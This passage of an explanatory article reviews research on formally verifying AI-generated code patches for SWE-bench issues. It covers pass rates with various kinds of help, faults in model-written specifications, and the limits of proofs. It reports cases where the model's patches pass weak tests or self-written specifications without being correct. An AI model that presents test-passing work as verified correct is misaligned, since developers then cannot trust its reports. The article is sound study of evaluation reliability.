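The paper treats these patches as flawed, but, as with PatchDiff's results, a patch can differ from the developer's without being wrong. If 22 in 77 of these patches were clearly wrong, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, that would be about 38 of Claude's 425 passing patches, or 9%, and many more would be uncertain.

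The search also didn't use the formal specifications, so although it shows that the tests miss many differences, it doesn't show that a verifier would have caught them.

### What a correct specification adds

Ma and colleagues then gave Claude various kinds of help:

| What Claude had besides the issue and the project | Issues whose patch passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
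| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| Correct requirements in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover the three verifiers. A correct formal specification raised the average to 95.1%. Some of that gain came from showing Claude where to make the change, but the average was still 6.9 points higher with the specification than with the location alone.

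Part of the rest may have come from requirements missing from the issue. In one scikit-learn task, the user suggested limiting a threshold to at most 1, but the developers set it to infinity, and their test requires that value. A specification that matches the test has to include this, so it gives Claude information that no one could work out from the issue. Ma and colleagues allowed such disclosures for 11 to 37 of the 500 issues, depending on the verifier. A correct specification can therefore help an agent pass an unfair test as well as write a better patch.

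The English requirements gave the highest pass rate, so a specification can help without being formal. But according to Ma and colleagues, only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. They found that when Claude had the English requirements, 80.0% of issues had a patch that passed the tests and survived the auditor's search. With formal specifications, an average of 94.2% passed both the tests and the verifier.

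But the auditor looked for any difference from the developer patch, while the verifier looked only for violations of the specification. A patch could pass the verifier and still differ from the developers' on something the specification leaves open. To compare the two fairly, Ma and colleagues would have to run the auditor on both sets of patches. Their results do allow a fair comparison between 58.2% with no help and 80.0% with the English requirements, a large improvement achieved without a formal proof.

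### When the agent writes the specification

A new bug has no developers' fix to base a specification on, so someone has to write the specification from the issue. Writing its own specification did not help Claude.

A specification can be too weak in the same way as a test suite. Suppose the only postcondition for the median function were that the result is one of the three inputs. The student's faulty program would fail verification, because for one ordering it returns no proper answer. But GenProg's wrong patch would pass verification, because it always returns one of the inputs.

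Ma and colleagues measured how often Claude's specifications had faults. They gave it only the issue and the project, and three AI auditors judged each specification. Between 46.0% and 61.4% passed, depending on the verifier. Here are the average failure rates for each requirement:

| Requirement | Specifications that failed it |
|---|---|
| It covers all the behavior the issue requires | 42.5% |
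| Correct code can satisfy it | 13.1% |
| Wrong versions of the functions it covers can't satisfy it | 3.9% |
| It allows every input the program should handle | 3.1% |
| Its axioms are true and don't assume the fix | 1.9% |

Claude usually specified functions correctly but often left some out. In the SymPy task about custom permutations, for example, several operations had to return the same kind of permutation. A specification covering only one operation would accept a patch that fixed only that operation.

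Verifying a patch against a specification that the model wrote itself adds little evidence that the patch is correct. When Claude had to write its own specification, it produced a patch that passed the tests for an average of 84.8% of issues, compared with 84.7% when the code also had to pass verification. The auditors rejected about half of the specifications Claude wrote for issues it solved. A model that misunderstands an issue can repeat the mistake in its specification, just as an agent can in tests it writes for itself.

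The auditors rejected 92.3% of the specifications Claude wrote for issues it failed to solve. Poor specifications may have caused some of those failures, but Claude probably also writes worse specifications and worse patches when an issue is harder.

Formal verification solves only part of the problem. With a complete specification, a patch can't pass just because nobody tested the right input. But someone still has to decide what the program should do, and about 44% of Claude's attempts to specify that failed the audit. Most of the difficulty therefore moves from choosing enough inputs to specifying enough behavior. Ma and colleagues tested only one model, and newer models may do better.

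A specification can also be useful without a proof. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair (2025)*, an industry experience report, found that specifications helped language models write better tests, especially for complex production code. The specifications helped with errors in logic and text handling but added little for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Limits of the guarantee

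Even a complete specification and a valid proof don't guarantee that the patched program works, because the proof depends on axioms that Ma and colleagues could only test. They ran the real functions and recorded 25.7 million results, none of which contradicted an accepted axiom. This is strong evidence, but as with any testing, an untried input could still reveal an error. The Lean specifications need only three axioms for all 500 issues, compared with 264 for Nagini, because Lean can often define a function fully or prove the result regardless of what the function does.

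The proof is also about a model of the Python patch, so someone has to establish that the model and the patch behave the same, which no verifier does. For the benchmark's own solutions, Ma and colleagues ran the model and the real function on many generated inputs. They couldn't run the Lean and Velvet versions directly, so an agent translated them back into Python, a step the paper calls "the weakest link in the guarantee." For Claude's patches, three AI judges decided whether the patch matched the verified code.

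The model also covers only a small part of the project, an average of 1.4 functions per issue with Nagini. A patch may change behavior outside that part, so developers would still need to run their ordinary tests to look for regressions.

Even the accepted specifications omit some requirements. In one Django issue, deleting an object didn't clear its identifier in memory. The English requirements forbid making an extra database query to clear it, but none of the three formal specifications do. The English requirements and all three specifications rule out the original bug, but a patch that satisfies one of the four doesn't necessarily satisfy the others.

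Some changes don't affect the values a program computes. Ma and colleagues tried their method on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and could not write a suitable formal specification for 22 of them with any of the verifiers. In 16 of these, the developers had only renamed or moved code. One task was to add the prefix `cmd-` to the names of six commands in the web browser qutebrowser. The commands do the same thing before and after the change, so a specification of what they compute would accept the old code too. A simple test for the new names would catch the difference.
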